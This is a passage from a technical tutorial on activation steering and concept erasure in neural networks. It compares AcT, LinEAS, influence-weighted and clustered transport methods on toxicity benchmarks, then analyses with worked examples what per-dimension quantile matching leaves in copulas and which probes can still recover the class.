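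The same procedure works on image generators, with averages taken over image positions instead of tokens. To learn a style such as cyberpunk, AcT used 2,048 image captions as the source and the same captions with style tags added as the target. On Stable Diffusion XL, full strength raised the share of images that a classifier recognized as having the style from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their original similarity to the caption. AcT could also remove unwanted objects. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when the prompt says not to include one, and raising the strength gradually made the elephant disappear.

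### Training all the lines together

AcT fits its lines one layer at a time, so it cannot adjust an earlier layer's edit to improve the match at a later one. The line that gives the best match at layer 3 may make layer 10 harder to match, but AcT has already fixed layer 3 by the time it reaches layer 10. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces LinEAS, which trains all the lines together by gradient descent. Like AcT, LinEAS uses one slope and one intercept per dimension.

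The loss adds up squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distances, another name for the squared transport costs that the barycenter minimizes. LinEAS computes one for every dimension $j$ of every steered layer $\ell$ and minimizes the total,

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\xi^{\ell,j}_{(i)} - \eta^{\ell,j}_{(i)}\big)^2.$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the source activations after all edits up to that layer, and $\eta$ for the target activations in the unedited network. With a single layer, AcT's formula gives the smallest possible loss, which is 2.45 in the example above. The two methods differ only when several layers interact. Both methods compare one dimension at a time, so neither loss penalizes differences in how dimensions vary together.

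A joint loss also makes it possible to choose which neurons to edit. LinEAS can add a *sparsity penalty* that grows as each slope moves away from 1 and each intercept moves away from 0. The penalty returns neurons whose edits contribute little to exactly slope 1 and intercept 0, which leaves them unchanged. A second penalty does the same for whole layers. On Qwen-7B, an open model from Alibaba, editing about 1% of the neurons reduced toxicity as much as editing all of them, and it harmed perplexity and MMLU less.

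Rodríguez and colleagues tested LinEAS with only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table gives the share of toxic continuations without the sparsity penalty on RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and TET, a harder set of prompts.

| Model | Steering | Toxic, RTP (%) | Toxic, TET (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.00 | 13.39 | 14.79 | 53.0 |
| | AcT | 1.60 | 7.76 | 14.78 | 52.4 |
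| | LinEAS | 0.73 | 4.02 | 15.46 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 4.30 | 18.62 | 8.49 | 48.3 |
| | AcT | 2.23 | 11.08 | 8.67 | 47.7 |
| | LinEAS | 2.30 | 12.09 | 8.38 | 48.1 |
| Qwen-7B | None | 3.92 | 25.16 | 10.67 | 74.3 |
| | AcT | 2.25 | 16.04 | 10.77 | 73.6 |
| | LinEAS | 1.88 | 15.39 | 10.83 | 73.6 |

LinEAS clearly beat AcT only on Gemma. Joint training may not explain all of that gain, because each method edited the type of layer that suited it best, and LinEAS had twice as many parameters. LinEAS also took 564 seconds to fit, compared with 16 for AcT.

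Joint training made a larger difference when two sets of maps, each fitted to a different one of five topics such as *elephant* and *night*, were applied in a row. Both topics appeared in 1.3% of the texts generated with AcT's maps, compared with 19% for LinEAS with sparsity and 17% when the model was simply asked to include both. For a single topic, AcT was more reliable than LinEAS. In images, ten people comparing the results of three steering methods chose LinEAS 63% of the time.

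### Weighting examples and clustering activations

AcT and LinEAS give every example sentence equal weight, although some toxic comments express toxicity far more clearly than others. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, October 2026) proposes weighting each sentence using an estimate of how much training the model a little more on it would raise the probability of completions that contain the concept, relative to completions that don't. Each layer has its own weights, because a sentence's influence can vary greatly between layers.

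The weights change how the sorted lists line up, because an example with twice the weight takes up twice as much of the range of ranks. Suppose the earlier target values {0, 0, 1, 7} have weights of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The value 7 then covers the upper half of the ranks, so the source values 0, 1, 2 and 3 pair with 0, 1, 7 and 7. The slope rises from 2.2 to 2.7, and the source mean moves to 3.75 instead of 2.

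On the main toxicity test with Gemma-2-2B, a language model acting as judge rated 34.4% of the unsteered continuations toxic. LinEAS lowered this to 9.5%, and the weighted version lowered it to 1.8% with the same MMLU score and slightly higher perplexity. On RealToxicityPrompts the improvement was much smaller, from 4.1% to 3.4%. Weighting also made AcT more effective on the main test, but it greatly reduced MMLU accuracy. On Llama-3.2-3B, plain AcT lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 51.7%, while weighted AcT lowered it to 27.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

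Clustered transport instead drops the assumption that one edit suits every way of expressing a concept. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) cluster the toxic and non-toxic activations separately, then use optimal transport to pair the clusters across the two sets. Their method, CHaRS, moves each activation by a mixture of the clusters' displacements, with more weight on nearby clusters. Unlike AcT, it uses distances in the full activation space. They reported lower toxicity than AcT on all three models they tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, toxicity was 1.03% instead of 1.80%, while perplexity rose from 10.36 to 10.61 and MMLU fell from 73.7% to 73.4%.

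That comparison omitted the mean shift, which had done about as well as AcT in the original toxicity tests. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, October 2026) added it and gave a proof that explains why the mean shift and the clustered method might behave alike. If clusters are weighted by size, their displacements always average to the difference in class means, however the method pairs them. Take two equally large toxic clusters at 0 and 10 and two equally large non-toxic ones at 4 and 8. Pairing them in order gives displacements of 4 and −2, while crossing them gives 8 and −6. Both pairs average to 1, the difference between the class means of 5 and 6. Clustering can therefore change the result only if different tokens receive clearly different mixtures of the displacements.

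With the default settings of the CHaRS code, every token receives nearly the same push. This is because the code fits four clusters to averages of whole texts, and these clusters lie much closer to each other than to any single token. Makarov compared CHaRS with the mean shift on toxicity and perplexity, using two models and two strengths. The methods were equivalent in all eight tests, within margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

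Sharper maps did better when the steering was strong. With 32 clusters fitted to individual tokens, and each token shifted mainly according to its nearest clusters, toxicity at three times the usual strength was 37–39% lower than with the mean shift on Gemma-2-2B and 51–61% lower on Granite-3.1-2B, a small model from IBM. But a nearly constant push built from the same clusters also left about 30% less toxicity, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from treating tokens differently. The main toxicity classifier was also trained on the same collection of comments as the maps. Two other classifiers both showed the gain on Granite, but only one showed it on Gemma.

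### How steering relates to erasure

Steering moves one class onto another, while erasure moves all classes onto a shared target. They are the same operation if the target is the non-toxic class and an exact quantile map moves only the toxic activations. Both classes then have the same marginals, as they would with any other shared target.

AcT's line matches the two classes less closely than the quantile map does. If the strength is 1 and the maps move only the toxic class, the classes still have equal means on the sentence averages used for fitting, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess on those averages. The variances generally differ, as 6.05 and 8.5 do in the example, and a nonlinear probe could use that difference. To suppress toxicity, Dixon and colleagues weight the toxic sentences, so the line maps the weighted toxic mean to the non-toxic mean, and the ordinary means generally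 differ too.

In use, however, AcT transforms both toxic and non-toxic inputs, because new sentences have no labels and lines folded into a model's weights affect every input. Applied to both classes, the line with slope 2.2 moves the toxic mean from 1.5 to 2 and the non-toxic mean from 2 to 3.1. The gap between the classes grows from 0.5 to 1.1.

If a dimension's value changes from $a$ to $\omega a + \beta$ for every input, with $\omega$ above zero, a linear probe can make exactly the same predictions as before by dividing its weight for that dimension by $\omega$ and adjusting its constant. At the first steered layer, this holds for all dimensions at once, and nonlinear probes can also undo the edit. The observed-range limit can make a few moved values equal to untouched values outside the range, but the method does not ensure that these collisions hide the class.

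The generated text can still change because the rest of the network stays fixed. Its later layers respond to activations as they did in training, so moving every activation toward the non-toxic region makes the output less toxic. A new probe, by contrast, can adapt to the edited activations because it is trained on them.

In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) precisely distinguish erasing a concept from switching it with a linear edit. Erasure requires zero covariance between the edited activation and the class label. *Switching* replaces a concept with its opposite, and requires the original covariance with its sign reversed. The affine map that achieves this with the least change to the activations subtracts exactly twice what LEACE subtracts.

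| Edit | Toxic mean | Non-toxic mean | Can a linear probe beat a constant guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move both classes to a shared target | 0 | 0 | No |
| Move only the toxic class | 1 | 1 | No |
| Add 2 to every activation | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Switch the classes | 1 | −1 | Yes |

The last three edits all put the toxic class where the non-toxic class used to be, and all three could make toxic text rarer, but only one hides the class from a linear probe. Some steering methods do erase the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that a common way to suppress a behavior, deleting an activation's component along the difference in class means, is a special case of LEACE. The proof assumes that the activations have mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension, with no covariance between dimensions, which usually requires whitening them first.

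Another weakness of toxicity scores as evidence of erasure is that a broken model also scores well. When Rodríguez and colleagues added the difference in means at every layer of DeepSeek-7B, only 0.07% of its continuations counted as toxic, the lowest figure in their comparison. But the model's perplexity rose from 8.49 to more than 1,000, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 23%, below chance.

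## Which moments become equal, and what information remains

When AcT's linear maps move only the toxic class, they give the toxic and non-toxic classes equal means on the fitting data. Exact quantile maps with a shared target go further and give every class the same marginal distribution in every dimension. For continuous activations, the table lists which statistics the classes share after mapping, which determines how well the class is hidden. It also lists which statistics keep their original values, which determines how much of the original data survives.

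| Statistic | Equal across classes afterwards? | Unchanged within each class? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and quantiles of one dimension | Yes | Not in general |
| Covariance of two dimensions | Not in general | Not in general |
| Ordinary correlation of two dimensions | Not in general | Only in special cases, such as linear maps |
| Rank correlation of two dimensions | Only if equal before | Yes |
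| Copula | Only if equal before | Yes |

### Homogeneous and mixed moments

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* separates *homogeneous* moments, which average a power of a single dimension, from *mixed* moments, which average a product of different dimensions. For example, the mean of $x_1^2$ is homogeneous and the mean of $x_1x_2$ is mixed. Each homogeneous moment depends on only one dimension's marginal distribution, so exact matching makes homogeneous moments of every order equal across classes. Mixed moments also depend on how the dimensions vary together, which matching each dimension separately need not equalize.

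In $d$ dimensions there are $\binom{d+n-1}{n}$ distinct moments of order $n$, and only $d$ of them are homogeneous. For BERT's 768 dimensions, the counts are:

| Order | Homogeneous (matched) | Mixed (generally not matched) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 0 |
| 2 | 768 | 294,528 |
| 3 | 768 | 75,791,872 |

Matching therefore equalizes all the means, 0.26% of the second-order moments and about one in 99,000 of the third-order moments. These shares don't measure how much information about the class is removed, because a few moments may contain most of it and many mixed moments may hardly differ between classes even before matching.

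Matching the marginals also removes part of the difference in the mixed moments. For class $k$, the average product of dimensions $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j \mid k] = \mu_i\mu_j + \rho_{ij,k}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations and $\rho_{ij,k}$ is the correlation within the class. Before matching, all of these can differ between classes. Afterwards the means and standard deviations are the same for every class, so any second-order difference that remains is a difference in correlation.

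### Overall mean and variance with a barycenter target

With the barycenter as the target, matching preserves each dimension's overall mean across all classes. The barycenter averages the classes' values rank by rank, so its mean is the weighted average of the class means, which equals the overall mean before matching.

The overall variance of a dimension cannot grow. At every rank $u$,

$$\sum_k w_k Q_k(u)^2 = \bar Q(u)^2 + \sum_k w_k\big(Q_k(u)-\bar Q(u)\big)^2 .$$

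Averaged over all ranks, the left side is the mean square of the original data, and the right side is the mean square after matching plus the average squared movement. Matching doesn't change the overall mean, so the variance falls by exactly the average squared movement. For the classes {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 5, 7, 9} from the earlier example, the overall mean stays at 4.25 and the variance falls from 6.1875 to 2.8125. The difference, 3.375, is the average squared movement in the table of targets.

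*Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables* (2011) derives this identity for equally weighted distributions, and also splits the squared transport cost between two distributions on a line into three parts:

$$(m_a-m_b)^2 + (\sigma_a-\sigma_b)^2 + 2\sigma_a\sigma_b(1-r).$$

The terms measure differences in location, spread and shape, and $r$ is again the correlation between the sorted lists. In the example, the terms are 12.25, 1.25 and 0. The shape term is zero because doubling every value of the first class and adding 1 gives the values of the second class. Most of the variance that matching removes here comes from the distance between the class means.

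The same reasoning covers higher even powers. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem that no even moment of an averaged quantile function exceeds the same moment of the pooled data. It also notes that averaging quantile functions preserves shape within families such as the normal distributions. For example, two equally weighted normal classes with means 1 and 3 and standard deviations 0.25 and 0.5 have a normal barycenter with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.375, while the pooled data have two peaks.

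These guarantees apply to each dimension separately and don't extend to combinations of dimensions. Suppose one class has the activations (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and an equally large class has (−3, 3) and (3, −3). The barycenter takes the values −2 and 2 in each dimension, so the first class becomes (−2, −2) and (2, 2) and the second becomes (−2, 2) and (2, −2). The variance of each dimension falls from 5 to 4, but the variance of their sum rises from 2 to 8. A later layer that adds these dimensions would receive more widely spread inputs.

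### What increasing maps leave alone

To describe dependence separately from the marginals, replace every entry of an activation with its rank within its class. The joint distribution of these ranks is the class's copula. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, states that the marginals and the copula together determine the whole distribution:

$$F_k(x_1,\dots,x_d) = C_k\big(F_{k,1}(x_1),\dots,F_{k,d}(x_d)\big).$$

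Here $F_k$ is the joint CDF of class $k$, the $F_{k,j}$ are its marginal CDFs and $C_k$ is its copula. For continuous variables the copula is unique (Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve, 2018, *Statistical dependence*). In the eight invented biographies, the two ranks are always equal for the women and always in opposite order for the men, so the classes differ only in how the two dimensions depend on each other.

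Per-dimension matching changes an activation's values but not their ranks, so each class keeps its copula. For example, when *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* gave a photograph of a Pekinese dog the pixel marginals of the goldfish class, the grass darkened slightly and the fur became reddish, but the picture was still recognizably a dog.

The matching preserves rank correlations for the same reason. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's is the probability that the two dimensions put two randomly drawn activations in the same order, minus the probability that they put them in opposite orders. Both depend only on the copula, as Tjøstheim and colleagues note. For the biographies, both are 1 for the women and −1 for the men, whichever increasing maps are used.

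The ordinary correlation, also known as Pearson's, depends on the marginals as well. Take two classes of four activations each, both with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in each dimension:

| Class | Activations | Correlation | Correlation after mapping 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 2, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 4) | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| B | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.02 |

Before the mapping, the classes have equal means and equal covariance matrices, so no quadratic probe can beat a constant guess. Mapping both classes to the same skewed target changes their covariances to 12.25 and 0.25, so a quadratic probe can now distinguish them. Spearman's correlation stays at 0.8 in both classes. The mapping makes existing information available to a simpler probe without adding any. A symmetric target, such as the standard normal, would have kept the two covariances equal.

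Nonlinear maps rarely preserve the ordinary correlation between two variables exactly. *Invariant correlation under marginal transforms* (Koike, Lin and Wang, 2023) identifies when the correlation stays the same whichever map is applied to both variables. For two continuous variables that can be swapped without changing their joint distribution, that distribution must be a mixture in which the variables are identical with some fixed probability and otherwise independent. Independence is the special case in which that probability is zero.

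### The information that remains

Let $X'$ be the activation after exact matching to a continuous target, and $Z$ the class. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing $X'$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$, and it is zero only if the two are independent. It equals the average *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of each class's distribution from the mixture of all classes, weighted by class probability. The KL divergence of a density $p$ from a density $q$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$.

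The calculation becomes simple once the target's CDF replaces every entry of $X'$ with its rank:

1. All classes now have the same marginals, so the conversion to ranks is the same for every class. It is also reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information about the class.
2. Within class $k$, the resulting list of ranks $U$ follows the class's copula, with density $c_k$.
3. Over all the data, $U$ follows the mixture $\bar c = \sum_k w_k c_k$.

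The remaining information is therefore

$$I(X';Z) = I(U;Z) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}\big(c_k \,\|\, \bar c\big).$$

The formula can measure the KL divergence between copulas directly because a copula is itself a probability distribution, as *Copula Variational Bayes inference via information geometry* (2018) points out. *MIND* (2021) uses a similar change of variables to show that the mutual information between two continuous vectors stays the same when ranks replace the values.

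Each KL term is zero only if $c_k$ equals the mixture, so the total is zero exactly when all classes share one copula. *Choosing the basis to compare multivariate distributions* (Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a mild continuity condition, increasing maps applied separately to each dimension can carry one distribution exactly onto another if and only if the two share a copula. If each class is jointly Gaussian, its correlation matrix determines its copula, so per-dimension matching erases the class completely whenever the correlation matrices agree, even if the means and variances originally differed.

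A small case shows the size of the numbers. Suppose that two equally large classes differ only in whether two dimensions tend to be on the same side of their medians. In class A they are on the same side with probability $p$, in class B with probability $1-p$, and the ranks are otherwise evenly spread. The mixture is then uniform, and the remaining information in bits is

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

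At $p = 0.5$ the classes have the same copula, and no information about the class remains. At $p = 0.75$ the activations retain 0.19 bits, and the best probe is right 75% of the time. At $p = 1$ they retain one bit, and the best probe is always right.

Weak dependence can add up across many dimensions. At $p = 0.55$, Spearman's correlation between the two dimensions is only 0.075 in one class and −0.075 in the other, and a single pair gives 0.007 bits of information about the class. Suppose that BERT's 768 dimensions formed 384 such pairs, independent of one another within each class. A probe that counted the pairs whose two values fell on the same side of their medians would predict the class with about 97.5% accuracy. A small average difference in correlation therefore does not show that a class is well hidden.

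If the original distributions are also continuous, each class's maps are reversible, so the class label and the matched activation together determine the original activation. A sufficiently flexible occupation classifier that also received the gender label could therefore do as well on the matched activations as on the originals. Two different original activations, one from each class, can become the same matched activation, and a classifier without the label can't tell them apart.

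Repeated values complicate the formula because they make the copula non-unique. If ties are broken at random and the target is continuous, the formula applies to the copulas that the tie-breaking produces.

### Probes that add and probes that multiply

A probe may be too simple to use the information that remains. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* extends the theorem on linear guardedness to polynomial probes. A degree-$N$ probe computes a weighted sum of products of up to $N$ entries, so a degree-2 probe can use $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$. If all moments up to order $N$ agree across classes, including mixed moments such as $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2]$, then no degree-$N$ probe achieves a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. If any of these moments differ, some degree-$N$ probe achieves a lower cross-entropy loss than that guess.

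Per-dimension matching meets this condition in full only for $N = 1$. For $N = 2$, all 294,528 cross-products would also need to have equal means across classes, which QLEACE, the paper's quadratic eraser, enforces. But a polynomial without cross-products uses only homogeneous moments, so per-dimension matching blocks it at any degree.

The same convexity argument reaches beyond polynomials. Consider an *additive* probe, which applies a separate function to each dimension and adds up the results:

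$$h(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j(x_j).$$

The functions $g_j$ can have any shape, as long as their averages are finite. For a convex loss $L$, the convexity step from the linear case gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(h(x),z)\mid z\big] \;\ge\; L\Big(b+\sum_j \mathbb{E}[g_j(x_j)\mid z],\; z\Big).$$

Each average on the right depends on only one marginal distribution. After matching, these averages are the same in every class, so the right side is the loss of a probe that always gives the same output. Therefore, no additive probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess.

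This covers boosted decision trees with a single split each and generalized additive models, which fit one curve per dimension. It also covers naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each dimension as if the dimensions were independent within each class.

Equal marginals are also necessary to block additive probes. If the classes' distributions differ in dimension $j$, then for some threshold $t$, the share of examples with $x_j \le t$ differs between classes. The function that returns 1 when $x_j \le t$ and 0 otherwise therefore has different class means. By the converse in *LEACE*, a linear probe on that one feature beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy. Equal marginals are thus necessary and sufficient to block additive probes, just as equal means are for linear probes.

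As with linear probes, the guarantee concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. The additive rule "woman if the sum exceeds 5" gets six of the eight biographies right, and no additive rule with a cutoff can do better. The women's activations (1, 1) and (4, 4) contain the same entries in each dimension as the men's (1, 4) and (4, 1), so any additive score has the same total over both pairs. The scores therefore cannot be above the cutoff for both women and at or below it for both men, so the rule makes at least one mistake on these four biographies. By the same argument, it makes at least one more on the other four.

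A probe that multiplies dimensions does not have this limit, because the product $(x_1-2.5)(x_2-2.5)$ is positive for every woman and negative for every man. An ordinary neural network can also separate the two classes without an explicit product, because it combines dimensions *before* applying a nonlinear function. For example, two hidden units with rectified linear activations can compute $|x_1-x_2|$, which is 0 for every woman and at least 1 for every man.

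Even if the classes also had equal correlations, a probe could still recover the concept, because a copula can contain dependence among three or more dimensions. Suppose three dimensions each take the values −1 and 1, and their product is always 1 in one class and always −1 in the other, with all allowed combinations equally likely. Any two of the dimensions are then independent in both classes, so the marginals, covariances and joint distributions of pairs are the same across classes. A degree-2 probe therefore does no better than a constant guess, but a degree-3 probe can classify every example correctly by multiplying the three values.

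### A lower bound on the cost of complete erasure

Completely erasing the class takes at least as much movement as per-dimension matching. Let $W_2^2(P,Q)$ be the smallest average squared distance that turns distribution $P$ into $Q$, and let $P_j$ and $Q_j$ be their marginals. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} W_2^2(P_j,Q_j) \;\le\; W_2^2(P,Q).$$

As with the quantile maps, this holds because any plan that moves $P$ onto $Q$ also moves each $P_j$ onto $Q_j$, so its transport cost in each dimension is at least the one-dimensional minimum.

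If $P$ and $Q$ share a copula, the one-dimensional optimal plans fit together into a single joint plan, and the two sides are equal. Alfonsi and Jourdain (2013) give a short proof in *A remark on the optimal transport between two probability measures*. Del Barrio and colleagues show that for distributions with finite variance, equality also implies a shared copula. The gap between the two sides therefore comes entirely from differences between $P$ and $Q$ in how their dimensions depend on one another.

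In the eight biographies, both one-dimensional costs between women and men are zero because the marginals already agree. The joint cost is 5, which makes the gap between it and the one-dimensional costs as large as it could be. Every one-to-one pairing of the women with the men happens to give this same average cost.

The bound also applies to erasure. A complete eraser moves all classes to one shared joint distribution, and in each dimension it moves them at least as much as moving them to that dimension's barycenter would. Any complete eraser therefore needs at least as much movement as per-dimension matching with barycenter targets. For two equally large classes, the smallest movement that achieves complete erasure is a quarter of the squared transport cost between them, or 1.25 for the biographies. One way to achieve this is to set the second number to 2.5 for everyone and leave the first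 unchanged, which removes all the information about gender and all the information in the second dimension.

The equality depends on using a cost that adds up across dimensions, as squared distance does. In one dimension the increasing map is optimal for any convex cost, but Alfonsi and Jourdain show that this doesn't extend to several dimensions, even when the copulas agree. Suppose the source points are (1, 0.07) and (7, 0.01), and the target points are (0.01, 7) and (0.07, 1). In each pair, the point with the larger first entry has the smaller second entry, so the source and target have the same copula. Matching each dimension separately sends (1, 0.07) to (0.01, 7) and (7, 0.01) to (0.07, 1), a total distance of 14.0. Swapping the destinations lowers this to 11.2, although it raises the total *squared* distance from 98.0 to 99.5.

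A copula also depends on the axes that define the dimensions. Del Barrio and colleagues compare a two-dimensional standard normal distribution with a uniform distribution on a square. When the axes are parallel to the square's sides, both distributions have independent dimensions and therefore the same copula. Rotating the axes by any angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees leaves the normal distribution's dimensions independent but makes the uniform distribution's dependent. For the biographies, changing the axes can help the eraser, because the one-dimensional costs between women and men along the two diagonals are 2.5 each, which add up to the full joint cost of 5.

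## When ignoring correlations does little harm, and when it fails

Per-dimension matching removes all information about class only if every class has the same copula. Real activations probably never meet that condition exactly, and checking it directly in 768 dimensions is impractical. But some common kinds of difference between classes leave the copula unchanged, and some probes and later layers can't use the differences that remain after matching.

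### Differences that matching removes

The simplest favorable case is a shift and a positive rescaling of each dimension. Suppose dimension $j$ of an activation from class $k$ has the form

$$x_j = a_{k,j} + s_{k,j}\,z_j, \qquad s_{k,j} > 0,$$

where $z$ is continuous and has the same joint distribution in every class. The entries of $z$ may depend on one another in any way. Ranking each dimension within its class cancels both the shift and the scale, so every class has the copula of $z$, and matching to a shared target leaves no information about the class. AcT's straight lines would also be exact in this case.

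The rescaling has to be positive. In the eight invented biographies, the women are at $(t, t)$ and the men at $(t, 5-t)$, so the men's second number is the women's multiplied by −1 and shifted by 5. The negative factor reverses the ranks, and matching removes nothing.

In text embeddings, a concept seems to be partly a shift between classes. According to *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026), the marginals of deep networks' representations are typically symmetric and close to Gaussian, so a first round of matching mostly moves each class's median to the same point.

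The classes must differ by more than a shift, though. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments, a nonlinear probe still recognized gender in BERT's activations 98.6% of the time after LEACE. If the classes differed only by a shift, LEACE would have erased gender completely, because it moves both class means to the same point and applies the same linear map to the deviations from those means.

A test with another embedding model also suggests that the classes differ by more than a shift. Saillenfest added the difference in class means to the embeddings of 628 short biographies and decoded the results back into text. If the classes differed only by a shift, the moved embeddings would have the same distribution as the other gender's. But only 46% of the gendered words in the decoded texts matched the new gender, compared with 98% when the embeddings came from biographies whose gendered words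 had been swapped. Neither result rules out a shift combined with a rescaling of each dimension, which per-dimension matching would remove.

Matching also erases the class if the dimensions are independent of one another within each class, whatever their marginals. *On the Convergence Rate of Gaussianization with Random Rotations* (2023) splits the gap between a distribution $p$ and the standard normal into two parts:

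$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \mathcal N(0,I)\big) = D(p) + \sum_j J_j .$$

The *dependence* $D(p)$ is the KL divergence of $p$ from the product of its marginals, and $J_j$ is the divergence of the $j$-th marginal from a standard normal. One pass of matching to a standard normal can bring every $J_j$ close to zero, but it does not change $D$. If the dimensions are independent within each class, $D$ is already zero, so a single pass gives every class the same distribution.

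### Probes and layers that use only low-order statistics

When the copulas do differ, the damage depends on what uses the activation next. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* writes a network's expected loss as a sum over the moments of its input, each multiplied by a derivative of the loss. The same expansion works for any smooth quantity $f(x)$ that a probe or a later layer computes. After matching, all classes have the same mean $\mu$, and up to second order

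$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid k] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac12\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(x_i,x_j),$$

with all derivatives taken at $\mu$. The first two terms are the same for every class. Only the last one depends on the class, and it multiplies each covariance by a mixed derivative, which measures how strongly $f$ responds to two dimensions in combination. A linear or additive probe has no mixed derivatives, so its average output is the same for every class. A network with small mixed derivatives would respond almost equally to all classes, even if their covariances differed a lot.

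A network is most likely to be in this state early in training. The coefficient of an order-$n$ term contains the factor $1/n!$, so high-order terms contribute little at first, provided the derivatives are well behaved. Training then aligns the derivatives with the moments that help the network predict, so the higher-order terms can grow.

### Two correlations of opposite sign

The method can fail with only two dimensions. Suppose two equally large classes are jointly Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension, and the correlation between the dimensions is +0.8 in class A and −0.8 in class B. Every marginal is a standard normal, and so is the barycenter, so the quantile map leaves every activation unchanged.

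A probe can still do well. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

$$\log\frac{p_A(x)}{p_B(x)} = \frac{2\rho\,x_1x_2}{1-\rho^2} \approx 4.44\,x_1x_2 \qquad\text{for } \rho = 0.8,$$

so the best guess is A when $x_1x_2$ is positive and B when it is negative. Two standardized Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. At 0.8 this is 79.5%, which is also the accuracy of the best possible probe.

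Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates $u = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. In class A, $u$ has variance 1.8 and $v$ has variance 0.2. In class B the two variances are swapped. Within each class, $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian, so they are independent. The classes now differ only by a positive rescaling of each dimension, so the same method removes all information about the class. With a barycenter target, both classes then have two independent dimensions of variance 0.8. The average squared movement is 0.4, the smallest that any complete eraser could achieve here.

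The rotation helps because it moves all of the dependence into the marginal terms, which matching can remove, without changing the total of the two. On the original axes, each class has a dependence of 0.51 (in natural-log units) and marginal terms of zero. On the rotated axes, the dependence is zero and the marginal terms add up to 0.51.

Other angles help less. In every row of this table, the classes have correlations of equal size and opposite sign after matching.

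| Rotation before matching | Size of the remaining correlation | Accuracy of the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.80 | 79.5% |
| 15° | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| 30° | 0.55 | 68.7% |
| 40° | 0.23 | 57.2% |
| 45° | 0 | 50% |

A rotation in two dimensions has one angle, while a rotation of BERT's 768 dimensions has 294,528. A single rotation can work perfectly if the classes are Gaussian and their covariance matrices have the same principal axes, but real data may not meet these conditions. Methods that rely on rotation therefore rotate many times.

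### How a later layer exposes the difference

Nobody has to rotate the axes deliberately for the difference to reappear in the marginals. Each unit in a network's next layer computes a weighted sum of the current dimensions, which amounts to choosing a new axis. The variance of such a sum is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j w_jx_j \,\Big|\, k\Big) = \sum_j w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j) + 2\sum_{i<j} w_iw_j\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(x_i,x_j).$$

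Matching makes each dimension's variance equal across classes, but not the covariances between dimensions. In the example, $x_1 + x_2$ has variance 3.6 in class A and 0.4 in class B. A probe that uses only this sum, and predicts A when its absolute value exceeds 0.99 and B otherwise, is right 74.2% of the time.

The nonlinear step that follows turns the difference in variance into a difference in means. If the unit replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is 0.76 for class A and 0.25 for class B, so a linear probe on the next layer can now beat a constant guess. Four rectified linear units are enough to compute $|x_1+x_2|$ and $|x_1-x_2|$. The first is larger than the second exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, so the network can recover everything the best probe could use.

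Summing many dimensions can make very weak correlations visible. Suppose all 768 dimensions have variance 1, and every pair has correlation 0.01 in one class and 0 in the other. The plain sum of all dimensions has variance 6,659 in the first class and 768 in the second. This ratio of 8.7 is almost as large as the ratio of 9 produced by the correlations of +0.8 and −0.8.

How strongly a layer responds to the leftover difference between classes depends on its weights. If each dimension enters the sum with a random sign, the covariance terms mostly cancel, and the variance in the first class typically differs from 768 by only about 11. A layer with weights unrelated to the concept may therefore hardly respond to the difference. Training a probe to find the class, however, pushes its weights toward values that make the difference large.

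### Image classifiers early and late in training

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* most directly tests how networks respond when only the marginals change. The researchers trained image classifiers on ordinary images and, throughout training, tested them on images edited with coordinatewise quantile normalization. This is the form of per-dimension matching that gave the Pekinese dog the pixel marginals of the goldfish class.

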